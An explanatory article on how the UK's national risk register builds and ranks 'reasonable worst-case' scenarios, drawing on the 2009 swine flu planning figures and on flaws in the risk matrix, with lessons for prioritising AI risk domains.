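# Reasonable worst-case scenarios in national risk registers, and what they teach about ranking AI risks

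## What a national risk register does

A national risk register is a government's published list of the emergencies it considers most serious, with estimates of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. It puts different dangers, such as a flood, a pandemic and a cyber attack, on one scale so that officials can compare them and decide what to prepare for. The United Kingdom has published one since 2008. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of civil contingencies, told a House of Lords committee that before COVID-19 other countries saw the British approach as a model of best practice. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the committee's report, concluded that the pandemic had exposed the system as deficient and too inflexible.

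### Two versions of one assessment

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the British government's classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country and its interests overseas. The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government, oversees both.

The NSRA dates from 2005, according to *Learning to Read Risks* (2023), from the Cabinet Office-commissioned UK Resilience Lessons Digest. The public register followed in 2008. It grew out of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which sets out who must prepare for emergencies, and a promise ministers made in the 2008 National Security Strategy. The government revised the register six times between 2010 and 2020, and again in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

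Before 2023, the public register and the NSRA had different structures. The 2023 edition was the first to follow the NSRA directly and to include the scenarios behind the scores. Some information remains secret. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) merges a number of the most sensitive risks into groups and plots only the average score of each group. The House of Lords committee put the 2019 NSRA at about 130 risks, while the 2025 public register covered 89. That difference is a poor measure of secrecy because the government changed its method between the two dates and moved long-term risks elsewhere. An outside reader can study the method and most of the results but cannot check the whole ranking.

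### How a risk enters the assessment

Each entry starts in a government department, which scans its own policy area for risks. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, for example, looks for environmental ones. Officials also consult scientists, academics, industry and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They aim for a representative set of risks rather than a list of everything that could go wrong, so that planners can prepare for common consequences, meaning effects that many risks share, such as mass casualties or loss of power.

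The department then writes what the government calls a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a two-week event in a large urban area, with services such as electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. While drafting, the department takes advice from outside experts, its own Chief Scientific Adviser, other departments, the intelligence community and industry. This step is important because the later scores apply to the scenario, not to flooding in general.

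Panels of technical and scientific experts, each under an independent chair, then challenge the assessment. They refine the department's submission, point out where it is uncertain, and resolve inconsistencies between impact scores. The UK government had set up five such panels and planned three more, according to its update on the COVID-19 Inquiry, the public investigation into how the country handled the pandemic (UK government, 2025). The panels cover subjects such as human welfare, behavioural science, security and essential services. In the 2021 account, the challenge came before scoring, but the current panels also look at the scores, so the two stages now overlap.

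The department estimates how likely the scenario is to occur within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts. It also estimates the impact across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the environment and international relations. It converts both estimates to scores from 1 to 5 and adds a confidence rating that reflects the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind it. The same template records what responders would need to cope and recover.

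The House of Lords committee described the approval process in 2021. Departmental Chief Scientific Advisers review the completed templates, and the Cabinet Office then compiles them. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, the Deputy National Security Advisers and committees of officials and ministers examine the whole set before approving it. Ministers therefore take part in the final assessment, but they see the evidence only after several rounds of technical review.

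When the committee wrote, the government went through this sequence every two years. It now updates risks as evidence or circumstances change, and the 2025 register was the first public edition to draw on those updates. If a risk's impact score rises substantially, officials give that risk priority in the national programme of emergency exercises, so a revised score can have practical effects quite quickly.

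### Who owns a risk

Each risk is assigned to a lead government department, the one that deals with the subject day to day. That department must assess the risk and plan for the emergency, and its Secretary of State answers for the plans. In its implementation report on the Resilience Action Plan (its programme for preparing the country for emergencies), the UK government (2026) defends this arrangement by saying that these departments have the most relevant expertise, relationships and powers.

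The department that writes and scores a scenario must also prepare for it, which is a weakness because a severe score can expose gaps in its own plans. In 2021 the Cabinet Office's civil contingencies team had what one witness called a refereeing role, but it had no power to formally audit a department's preparedness. Expert panels can challenge an assessment that looks too mild, but that alone does not show whether the resulting plans would work.

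After the COVID-19 Inquiry called for stronger leadership from the centre of government, the government kept lead departments but gave the Cabinet Office a share of the work on "whole-system" risks, those that disrupt many parts of society at once. In a national power outage, for example, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero would work with the National Energy System Operator to restore supply, the health and education departments would deal with the effects on hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate the overall response. Ministers decided against moving all of this work to the centre because they feared that duplicate responsibilities would leave people unsure whom to deal with.

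The Cabinet Office's COBR Directorate has led the system since 2025. It is named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers meet in a crisis, and it combines the teams for long-term resilience and immediate response. The Cabinet Office also developed a programme of independent panels to scrutinise plans for the highest-impact crises, and ran a pilot in December 2025.

### Who uses the result

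Central planners use the assessment to work out what the country should be able to do in an emergency. They turn the scenarios into planning assumptions, which are figures or descriptions that planners prepare for without claiming that they will come true. An internal review, the National Capabilities Assessment, then compares those assumptions with how well the government could prevent, withstand, respond to and recover from a given impact. The 2026 review covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team tried to find faults in it. Because planners work from consequences that different risks have in common, one capability can serve several risks, as a system for treating mass casualties does after a fire, a terrorist attack or a flood.

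Much of the response happens locally. England has 38 local resilience forums and Wales has four, with equivalent bodies in Scotland and Northern Ireland. A forum is a partnership of emergency services, local authorities, health bodies and other agencies, and it has access to a classified version of the NSRA. Under the 2004 Act, the main responders must assess risks, make emergency plans and warn the public. Transport and utility companies have lighter duties, mainly to cooperate and share information.

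Forums use Community Risk Registers to adapt the national assessment to their own areas. Flooding, pandemics and terrorism rank high everywhere, but other priorities vary. Lincolnshire plans for surges from the North Sea, and Gloucestershire includes cybersecurity for local services. Local planning therefore starts from the national scores, but a forum may reasonably rank its risks differently.

The public register also serves businesses, charities and academics. A company can use it to check whether its continuity plan would survive a long power cut or months of staff absence. Suppliers read it to see where investment may go. Defence Online (2026), a trade publication, predicts that listing cyber attacks on water, data and police infrastructure will speed up investment in protection. Some public bodies borrow the method. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)*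 (2025) applies techniques from the NSRA to infectious diseases and other health threats.

The House of Lords committee found in 2021 that local forums, voluntary groups and businesses struggled to get the information they needed, and it blamed a government habit of defaulting to secrecy. The government has published fuller public editions since 2023, partly in response.

### The July 2026 edition

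The UK government published the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. It contains 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The linked scenarios appear to be variants of a single risk, such as tidal, river and surface-water flooding.

The two risks with both the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25% are a pandemic and a failure of water infrastructure that leaves people without drinking water. Officials raised the impact score for the water failure after new analysis showed much greater effects on essential services than they had expected. A national power outage has the same impact score but a lower likelihood. New entries include a "digital resilience failure", interference in democratic processes, disruption to the criminal justice system and a cyber attack on water infrastructure. Several of these changes draw on earlier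 events, including the global IT outage of July 2024 and reported attacks on water companies.

The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are long-term problems that gradually do damage, such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance (the growing ability of microbes to survive drugs). They last appeared in the public register in 2020. Officials now assess them separately because a method built to estimate the chance and impact of an event works less well for a continuing problem. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) identifies 26 chronic risks in seven themes.

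Chronic and acute risks affect each other. Climate change makes some floods more likely, and a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against secondary infections. The UK government lists artificial intelligence as a chronic risk, but also expects departments to show how it changes acute risks. For example, AI can automate some of the work in a cyber attack and let less skilled attackers take part.

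### Ranking AI risks

A government can treat AI as one influence among many on floods, attacks and outages, but people who assess AI systems have to divide the subject more finely. They usually work with AI risk domains, which are classes of harm from AI that they assess as a unit, such as cyber attack, biological misuse or loss of control (an AI system acting in ways that people can no longer correct or stop). Each domain needs its own specialists and tests. A security engineer can judge whether a model helps someone break into a network but may know little about whether it helps someone grow a virus. A small team with a few weeks before a model's release cannot examine every domain in depth, so it has to choose an order, even if it never writes one down.

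One way to choose is by worst-case severity, starting with the domain whose worst outcome would be the most severe. Another is by expected harm, which is the sum of every possible level of harm, each multiplied by its probability. The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose a household has money to reduce either its risk of burst pipes or its risk of fire, and the risks are as follows (the figures are invented).

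| Risk | Minor event | Major event | Expected loss per year | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | £500, 1 in 10 each year | £10,000, 1 in 50 each year | £50 + £200 = £250 | £10,000 |
| Fire | £2,000, 1 in 100 each year | £300,000, 1 in 3,000 each year | £20 + £100 = £120 | £300,000 |

Fire ranks first by worst-case severity, because its worst outcome costs thirty times as much as that of burst pipes, but burst pipes rank first by expected harm, at about twice the yearly loss. A family that could pay for a ruined floor but could never rebuild its house has good reason to deal with fire first. But worst-case severity ignores probability, so an assessor who relied on it alone would keep the same domain at the top however unlikely the danger became. Expected harm accounts for probability, but it requires estimates for every level of harm, which are hard to make for a technology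 with a short record. The national register gives both a likelihood and an impact, but usually for a single scenario. Multiplying the two for burst pipes would count the major burst and leave out the £50 a year that the household loses to small leaks.

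## What makes a worst case "reasonable"

How serious a risk looks in the register depends largely on how severe a scenario officials write for it. The reasonable worst case is the government's rule for choosing that severity. The rule's wording has changed over the years, and its meaning has changed slightly as a result.

### How the definition has changed

The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) described the reasonable worst case as "a challenging manifestation of the scenario after highly implausible scenarios are excluded". By 2020 officials had changed this to the "worst plausible manifestation" of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely variations. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 register, kept that wording and gave its purpose as "proportionate planning". The UK government's 2026 guide replaces "manifestation"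 with "version" and "variations" with "extremes", but otherwise keeps the definition.

The rule became stricter after the 2015 text. That text asked for a challenging scenario, and scenarios of many sizes would be hard for responders to handle. The later texts ask for the worst plausible scenario, which rules out milder ones. They also exclude what is unlikely, whereas the 2015 text excluded only what was implausible. A repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, is plausible because such a pandemic has happened once, but it is unlikely in any given year.

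None of these definitions gives a probability below which a version of a risk counts as "highly unlikely", and the finished scenarios do not imply one. If officials had taken the worst version of every risk that passed a fixed probability, the scenarios would cluster near that probability, but the probability scale for them runs from under 0.2% to over 25%. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to the House of Lords committee in 2021, Sam Hilton complained that he could not tell how officials chose the scenarios or made them comparable. Hilton, then a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had interviewed a dozen current and former civil servants.

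The House of Lords committee described the scenario more loosely than the official definition does, as a subjective judgement somewhere between the worst thing that could possibly happen and the most likely outcome. The committee drew this from evidence by Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and it is probably closer to what officials do than the official definition is. Two competent teams could pick different points in that range for the same risk without breaking a rule.

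To build a scenario for a health risk, UKHSA analysts first list its drivers, such as how people behave, what medical technology is available and how the disease spreads. They then judge how each driver would develop over five years if the outcome were severe. The scenario combines these assumptions, so its likelihood depends on how many of them the analysts set near the bad end of the range.

### How it differs from a forecast or a stress test

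Pandemic influenza is the best-documented example. In the scenario the government used for years, up to half the population would fall ill during one or more waves lasting 15 weeks. Up to 4% of those with symptoms would need hospital care, a quarter of them in critical care, and up to 2.5% of those with symptoms would die. In a country of about 60 million people, that comes to as many as 750,000 deaths. These figures come from a planning document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence.

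The influenza figures, including the 750,000, leave out the effects of hand hygiene, antiviral drugs, antibiotics and modern hospital care, according to another official document, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Officials left these out because their effect depends on the virus, which nobody can know in advance. The 750,000 is therefore not a forecast of the toll after the government has acted, since a good forecast would allow for what people do in response.

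During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the UK government had both forecasts and worst-case planning assumptions. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review of the response for the UK's four health ministers, found that the modellers' forecasts of the second wave were very accurate. Officials never used those forecasts in public because they were still focused on the worst-case assumptions.

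A reasonable worst case is usually much more severe than the most likely case, but it can be much milder than the worst conceivable one. Officials knew of no link between how easily an influenza virus spreads and how sick it makes people. A planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) therefore concluded that a virus could spread easily and make people very sick, and that pandemics significantly more serious than the reasonable worst case were possible.

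A stress test, by contrast, starts from a system, such as a hospital or a mortuary service, and applies a shock to find where the system fails. Nobody has to estimate how likely the shock is. The Home Office did something close to this in May 2009, when it asked whether English and Welsh regions could manage the deaths from a pandemic. The regions were making progress in planning for 55,000 deaths, though some areas still caused concern. At 210,000 to 315,000 deaths there were gaps, which grew as the number approached 750,000. A reasonable worst case can supply the shock for such a test, but on its own it doesn't show whether services would cope.

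### The argument for planning this way

The official case for the method is brief. The 2026 guide justifies it by saying that planners have to look beyond the most likely outcomes, and that this approach keeps preparations proportionate and effective. The Department of Health's *Independent Review of the Swine Flu Response*, a memorandum to Hine's review, likewise listed preparing "proportionately in relation to the risk" among the government's aims. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

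1. A plan needs a concrete size, because people have to buy, build or train a definite amount of something.
2. A plan that fits the most likely event leaves the country short if a severe one comes.
3. A plan that fits the worst conceivable event wastes resources that would do more good elsewhere.
4. Planners should therefore prepare for a severe but plausible event.

Planners need a number to decide how many doses to stockpile. Before 2009 the government held enough antiviral drugs to treat half the population, the same share that falls ill in the influenza scenario. But needing numbers for a plan doesn't mean each risk should have only one. The Home Office, for example, checked the regions against three levels of deaths.

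Planning for the likely case is most dangerous when supplies take a long time to obtain. A government that waits until a pandemic proves severe before it signs vaccine contracts will probably get its doses later than other countries. The danger is smaller for anything officials can expand quickly, such as a telephone helpline. Hine described an alternative to assuming the worst, in which ministers judge which outcome is most likely, watch events closely and change course when necessary. That would be reckless for vaccines, but it can work for the parts of a response that are quick to scale up, provided the early data are good enough to show when to do so.

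The claim about waste also holds for only some preparations. Treating millions of patients with a disease that kills most of them would need more hospital capacity than any country could afford to keep idle. Other extreme risks are cheap to prepare for. Hilton's example was a supervolcano that stops food production worldwide. To prepare for it, a country could store mushroom spores and bacteria that feed on wood and that people could then eat. Whether or not that idea would work, preparing for a larger disaster does not always cost more. High costs may justify limiting spending, but the assessment should still include the extreme case, because ministers need to know about a risk before they can sensibly decide not to prepare for it.

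Even if all three premises are sound, they don't determine which scenario to choose, because any scenario between the likely case and the worst conceivable one is "severe but plausible" to some degree. In practice officials sometimes applied proportionality twice. They chose 750,000 deaths as the reasonable worst case, and then in 2010 told local planners to be ready for 210,000 to 315,000. Hine thought it would be unsatisfactory if the national plan implied that responders could handle many thousands more deaths than they were equipped for. She recommended that ministers decide openly which level to plan for.

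### Plausible enough to happen, or affordable enough to prepare for

A worst case can be called reasonable because it could realistically happen or because a government could be expected to prepare for it. The official definitions are worded in terms of plausibility, but their stated purpose is proportionate planning, so cost can influence the choice of scenario without anyone saying so.

Hilton argued that this had happened with influenza. His main evidence was what the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told the Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2011. Ferguson said the worst case would have been a bird flu that spread easily between people and killed 60% of those who caught it. People felt this was "almost unpreparable for". They used the 1918 pandemic instead because it was reasonable for the National Health Service to plan for, and reasonable in cost.

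The official account is different but compatible. Hine reported that a group of experts led by the Department of Health had based the upper figure on an analysis of 20th-century pandemics. The 1918 virus killed around 2% of the people it affected, which is close to the 2.5% in the scenario. The experts may well have taken the number from past pandemics, while cost ruled out the more extreme alternative. Ferguson's remark is good evidence about influenza because he was explaining why a specific option was dropped, but it is one remark about one risk. Hilton also cited an OECD comparison and a Cabinet Office submission as signs that the government generally builds its scenarios this way, though he added the caveat "if this is correct".

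The distinction matters because the register compares scenarios. Suppose two diseases each have a 5% chance of killing at least 50,000 people within five years and a 1% chance of killing 500,000 (the figures are invented). A cheap vaccine exists for one, and nothing works against the other. If officials ask what could plausibly happen, both diseases get a scenario of 500,000 deaths. If they ask what they could afford to prepare for, the disease with the vaccine gets 500,000 and the other gets 50,000. The disease with no defence then looks ten times less harmful than the one with a vaccine.

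Hilton found a large discrepancy of this general kind in the 2020 register. It appeared to treat a financial crisis as ten times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging than other government estimates did. Those estimates put the cost of a crisis at 63% of a year's national output. Hilton did not show that affordability explained the gap, but the gap suggests that the people who wrote that entry understood "reasonable" differently from those who wrote the one on influenza.

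Both questions are legitimate, but they belong at different stages. Scientists can say how severe a plausible event would be. Deciding how much of it the country should pay to prepare for is political, and Hine recommended leaving that decision to ministers. When officials make it while drafting the scenario, readers of the register see a smaller risk and can't tell that cost was the reason.

### Swine flu in 2009

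Swine flu shows what happens when an event turns out far milder than the worst case. The first public register, in 2008, put an influenza pandemic at the top of its list, and the government prepared for a severe one. In late April 2009, the news from Mexico seemed to justify this. Officials there had reported 149 deaths among 878 cases, although laboratories had confirmed the new H1N1 virus in only 18 of those deaths.

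In June the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers during a crisis, urgently asked its modellers for new planning figures. The government published revised worst cases three times that year. Hine's review gives the following sequence.

| Date | Share of population falling ill | Worst-case deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Plan before the pandemic | Up to 50% | 750,000 |
| 16 July 2009 | Up to 30% | 65,000 |
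| 3 September 2009 | Up to 30% | 19,000 |
| 22 October 2009 | Up to 12% | 1,000 further deaths |

By 18 March 2010 the recorded death toll was 457. The July figure was about 140 times that. The October figure was much closer to the outcome. It counted only deaths still to come, and about 320 people died after the end of that month.

A worst case can be reasonable even if it does not occur. The July figure has to be judged by what scientists knew at the time. To work out how deadly the virus was, they needed to know how many people had caught it. Many people with swine flu had few symptoms or none, so surveillance missed them, and the virus looked deadlier than it was. The September figure was lower because better data had reduced the upper limit of the estimated death rate from 0.35% of those ill to 0.1%. Planning assumptions should be revised in this way as the evidence improves.

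Some of Hine's interviewees had a more serious complaint, that if planners take the most pessimistic value for every parameter, the chance of the whole combination becomes "vanishingly small". Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that half the population falls ill and, independently, a 1 in 10 chance that 2.5% of patients die. The chance of both is 1 in 100. (The chance of at least 750,000 deaths would be a little higher, because other combinations can reach that total, and an exceedance curve would count them all.) Each assumption might be reasonable, but the combination is much less likely than either one alone. The planning document behind the 750,000 figure warned that combining the numbers could be misleading and that such a high toll was "relatively unlikely", but still used it as the national planning figure.

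The term also caused trouble. England's Chief Medical Officer was careful to tell journalists that 65,000 deaths was a planning figure, not a prediction. Some reported it responsibly, but the impression spread that the government expected 65,000 deaths. About 30 people in Britain had died by then. Hine's interviewees generally agreed that "reasonable worst case" was unhelpful because it made the event sound fairly likely. She asked the health departments to reconsider the phrase, and she asked the chief scientific adviser to set up a group to review how officials calculated the scenarios, but she did not propose a new method herself.

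Contributors also told Hine that it was difficult to switch from a plan for a worse pandemic to a more proportionate response. Staff went on testing suspected cases, tracing their contacts and giving out preventive drugs for longer than some experts thought useful, while local outbreaks put health services under extreme pressure. This is a drawback of planning around a severe scenario, since a team that has rehearsed only that scenario may respond to milder emergencies in the same way.

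Whether the money was well spent is harder to judge. Williams (2010), in the magazine *Public Finance*, reported Hine's estimate of the total public cost as £1.2 billion. More than half of that went on vaccine deals, antiviral drugs and equipment bought in anticipation of a pandemic. The government valued a life saved at £1.6 million in its own appraisal, so the programme would have needed to prevent about 750 deaths to pay for itself, not counting any illness avoided. Hine concluded that nobody could know how many deaths it had prevented. She still judged the preparations good value, because ministers had to decide before they knew how severe the virus would be, and because the next one might be worse.

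The government could have avoided some of the cost while still planning for a severe pandemic. It ordered 90 million doses of Pandemrix from GlaxoSmithKline, which had refused to include a break clause, and took just under 35 million after negotiations. The other supplier, Baxter, had accepted a break clause, and officials used it. Hine recommended more flexible contracts. A government with the right to cancel can prepare for a severe event and pay much less if a mild one arrives, which eases the trade-off between over-preparing and under-preparing.

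The Commons Science and Technology Committee returned to the episode in March 2011. According to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu*, its members accepted that the 65,000 figure had been useful to emergency responders such as the health service, but said it had led to sensationalised reporting. They called better communication of risk and uncertainty "absolutely essential". UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011) records that they also criticised the distance between the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and the national risk assessment. That criticism concerned the choice of scenarios as well as their presentation, because an adviser who isn't involved in the assessment cannot challenge a scenario before officials adopt it.

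An obvious remedy is to publish a most probable scenario next to the worst one. Hine's proposal that SAGE release its forecasts regularly would have had much the same effect. Publishing both scenarios would have helped in October, when the modellers had good data and their forecasts were accurate, but less in July, when a "most probable" figure would have rested on the same incomplete case counts as the worst case. That figure might have been badly wrong while sounding more authoritative. Publishing a range in July, and saying plainly what scientists did not yet know, would have been more honest than publishing either number.

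The government responded to the committee in May 2011 (UK Parliament, *Government response*, 2011), but the phrase was still in the register in 2015 and is there today. Officials now attach clearer warnings to it, and UKHSA says that its scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen. In the 2026 guide's pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. The page says the true share could be higher or lower but doesn't give a most likely figure.

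## How one scenario becomes a place in the ranking

Officials plot each scenario's likelihood and impact scores on a grid called a risk matrix. A risk's position depends on the danger itself, but also on where officials drew the lines between scores, how they combined different kinds of harm, and how many years ahead they looked.

### The two scales

The likelihood bands below come from the UK government's 2026 guide. The example figures for deaths and cost come from the UK's *National Risk Register* (2023), and the 2025 edition repeated them.

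| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Likelihood here means the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the period. The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because officials regard every risk in the assessment as fairly unlikely. A scenario with a 30% chance gets the same score as one that is almost certain. The top band for deaths has no upper limit, so 2,000 deaths and 1,000,000 deaths both score 5.

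Each step on the scales multiplies the likelihood or impact, so that very different dangers fit on one chart. On an ordinary scale from 0 to 100%, chances of 0.1% and 1% would look almost identical, although the second is ten times the first. When the House of Lords committee examined the system in 2021, one extra point meant a tenfold increase in likelihood or impact, but an extra point of likelihood now means roughly a fivefold increase.

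For accidents and natural hazards, departments estimate the percentage from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious acts, analysts weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. They then express the likelihood in the intelligence profession's standard terms for probability. The lowest term, "remote chance", covers 0 to 5%, which includes the three lowest likelihood scores, so analysts need more precise evidence to decide whether such an attack scores 1, 2 or 3. Sir Patrick Vallance told the House of Lords committee that calculating the two kinds of likelihood differently could lead to "a potentially skewed planning and funding system".

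### Combining seven kinds of harm

Officials score each scenario from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They then reduce the seven scores to one. In 2021 Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the House of Lords committee that officials averaged the scores and that the result was not meaningful. The 2023 and 2025 registers say only that officials "combined" the scores. The UK government's 2026 guide describes impact as driven by "the most severe consequences across seven dimensions", which suggests that the highest score largely or wholly determines the result.

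The choice of rule can change the order of risks, as three invented examples show.

| Invented risk | Scores on the seven dimensions | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated medicine | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Long rail shutdown | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Severe pandemic | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging the scores ranks the rail shutdown well above the contaminated medicine, even though the medicine kills more than 1,000 people. Ranking by the highest score puts the medicine above the shutdown, but it also ties the medicine with a pandemic that does extreme damage in every dimension. Using the highest score is therefore better than averaging for catching risks that are terrible in one dimension, but it is worse for showing when a risk is terrible in all of them.

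Officials had probably stopped using a simple average before 2026. An average of seven scores rounds to 5 only if they add up to at least 32 out of 35. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gave a 5 to a radiation release from an overseas nuclear site, which seems unlikely to do near-maximum damage in all seven dimensions. A switch from averages to highest scores in 2026 would also have moved many risks up the matrix, but that year's top row appears to contain the same five risks as in 2025, plus the failure of water infrastructure.

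A single revision raised the water failure's impact score from 1, the lowest possible, in the 2025 register to 5 in 2026. If the highest score on any dimension sets the overall impact score, a higher score for essential services alone is enough to move a risk from the bottom row to the top. If the scores were averaged instead, raising one dimension from 1 to 5 would add little more than half a point.

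A highest-score rule also assumes that a given score means the same amount of harm in every dimension. If a 3 for deaths counts the same as a 3 for cost, each death is equivalent to very roughly £2 million to £5 million, and at a score of 4 this rises to £5 million to £10 million. It rises because the cost bands grow tenfold at each step and the death bands only fivefold. The published method gives no reason for valuing a death more highly in a larger disaster. The increase may be a side effect of choosing round numbers, but it affects which risks reach the top row.

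### Two years or five

According to the UK government's 2026 guide, officials look ahead two years rather than five for malicious acts because such threats can change much faster.

Before the 2022 assessment, officials assessed every risk over a two-year period. Roger Hargreaves defended this to the House of Lords committee, arguing that uncertainty grows with the length of the period. Vallance disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee recommended five years for all risks, and also 15 years for chronic, unlikely and especially serious ones. The government adopted the five-year period for everything except malicious acts.

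The UK government's 2023 register used one scale for both kinds of risk "to allow like-for-like comparison", but the scores cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. Suppose a terrorist attack has a 3% chance of happening within two years, which scores 3. The chance of no attack in two years is 97%. Five years is two and a half times as long, so at a constant rate the chance of no attack in five years is 0.97 to the power of 2.5, or about 92.7%. The chance of an attack within five years is therefore about 7.3%, which scores 4.

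The same thing happens to any malicious risk with a two-year chance between about 2% and 5%, and to those in the upper part of each lower band and of the next band up. A flood can therefore get a higher likelihood score than an attack that is equally likely each year.

Officials don't want to forecast attacks five years ahead because the rate may change. Police might break up the group that is planning an attack, or the attackers might get better weapons. But officials could still compare the two kinds of risk by giving every likelihood as a chance per year. The attack in the example would have a chance of about 1.5% a year, which readers could compare directly with the yearly chance of a flood.

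### One point on a curve

A flood can damage a few cellars or submerge a city, and each level of harm has its own probability. An exceedance curve shows, for each level of harm, the probability of at least that much harm in a stated period. The curve can only fall or stay level as the harm increases, because any flood that damages 10,000 homes also damages at least 1,000.

Reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers against very large losses, use these curves to set prices. Suppose an insurer wants cover for storm losses between £100 million and £500 million. The reinsurer pays nothing for a £90 million storm, £50 million for a £150 million storm and £400 million for any storm above £500 million. To work out its average payout, it needs the chance of losses passing every level from £100 million to £500 million, not just the probability of one severe storm. The area under the curve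 between those two levels is the expected payout, which is the starting point for the price.

An entry in the register records roughly one point on such a curve, the scenario's harm and its likelihood. The point is approximate because no real event matches a scenario exactly. Officials presumably mean the likelihood of an event about that bad or worse, but the published method does not make this explicit.

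A few risks have more than one point. The register adds a scenario when a different version of a risk would have substantially different effects or need different plans. In 2025, for example, a failure of the national electricity network scored 5 for impact and a regional failure scored 3. A reinsurer would want far more than two points, but it can draw on long records of storms and models that simulate thousands of years of weather. For a terrorist attack or an unknown virus, officials would have to draw most of the curve from expert judgement, and the part showing the worst outcomes would be the least certain.

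### How leaving out extremes can reverse a ranking

The part of the curve missing from the register can matter more than the part included. Here are two invented risks, with the chance of each outcome over five years. The outcomes for each risk are mutually exclusive.

| | Outcomes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 20% chance of 1,000 deaths; 1% chance of 2,000 | 200 + 20 = 220 |
| Risk B | 20% chance of 10 deaths; 1% chance of 1,000; 0.1% chance of 1,000,000 | 2 + 10 + 1,000 = 1,012 |

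B has more than four times the expected harm of A. Their exceedance curves show where that harm comes from.

| Deaths | Chance of at least this many from A | Chance of at least this many from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 21.1% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 1.1% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0.1% |

The area under each curve equals the expected deaths. For B, the first 10 deaths contribute about 2 (10 × 21.1%), the next 990 contribute about 11 (990 × 1.1%), and the remaining 999,000 contribute 999 (999,000 × 0.1%). Almost all of B's expected deaths come from an outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance.

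Now suppose that officials exclude every outcome with a chance below 1%. A's expected deaths stay at 220, while B's fall from 1,012 to 12. A then ranks first by a wide margin, and the assessment leaves out about 99% of B's expected harm.

Scoring B on its excluded million-death outcome would not correct the ranking, because A would still be higher on the matrix. B would get a 5 for impact and a 1 for likelihood. A's worst outcome also scores 5 for impact, because it involves more than 1,000 deaths, and it is ten times as likely. To make the matrix reflect B's severity, an assessor would have to include the extreme case and add impact scores above 5.

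The real process has no 1% cut-off. The UK government's 2025 register included an accident involving a large passenger ship, with a likelihood below 0.2%. Officials drop extremes while they write the scenario for each risk, so an unlikely disaster can appear as a separate entry but be left out if it is the worst version of a more common risk. B's million-death outcome might get into the register if a department listed it as a risk in its own right. The definition of a reasonable worst case would exclude the same outcome, with the same likelihood and number of deaths, if the department treated it as a highly unlikely version of B.

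A good objection to ranking by expected harm here is that B's position depends on the 0.1% figure, and nobody can measure such a small probability accurately. If the true chance were 0.01%, B's expected deaths would be 112 and A would rank first. But assessors can order the two without a precise figure, because B ranks first whenever the chance of a million deaths is above about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Experts who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above that threshold. If they don't, the assessment should record that the order is uncertain. Leaving the outcome out would treat its probability as zero, which nobody in the argument believes.

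### Criticism of the matrix

The House of Lords committee concluded that the matrix "may be misleading and lead to a false sense of confidence", particularly about which risks deserve priority. Much of the problem was in the likelihood estimates; the committee found that their uncertainty could span at least a factor of ten, especially for malicious risks, for which there are few statistics. A scenario with a true chance between 0.8% and 8% could score 2, 3 or 4 on today's scale.

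In the 2023 and 2025 registers, each risk's own page has lines showing how far off its position might be, but the main matrix leaves them out. Many readers will look only at the main matrix, where a well-measured risk and a rough guess are plotted the same way.

Sorting numbers into bands discards information, so some errors would remain even with better estimates. Suppose one risk has a 24% chance of killing 900 people and another has a 6% chance of killing 1,100. Both score 4 for likelihood, but the first scores 4 for impact and the second scores 5. The second therefore ranks higher, even though its expected deaths are 66, compared with 216 for the first.

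The bands also create ties. In the 2025 register, eight entries shared the middle cell, with a score of 3 on both scales. They included the loss of all fixed and mobile communications, poor air quality and an outbreak of African swine fever. The matrix does not rank these eight against each other. Lord Ricketts, a former National Security Adviser, made a similar complaint to the House of Lords committee about the 2020 edition, which had 38 risks and five levels on each axis. He did not think it was "much guide to prioritising resources".

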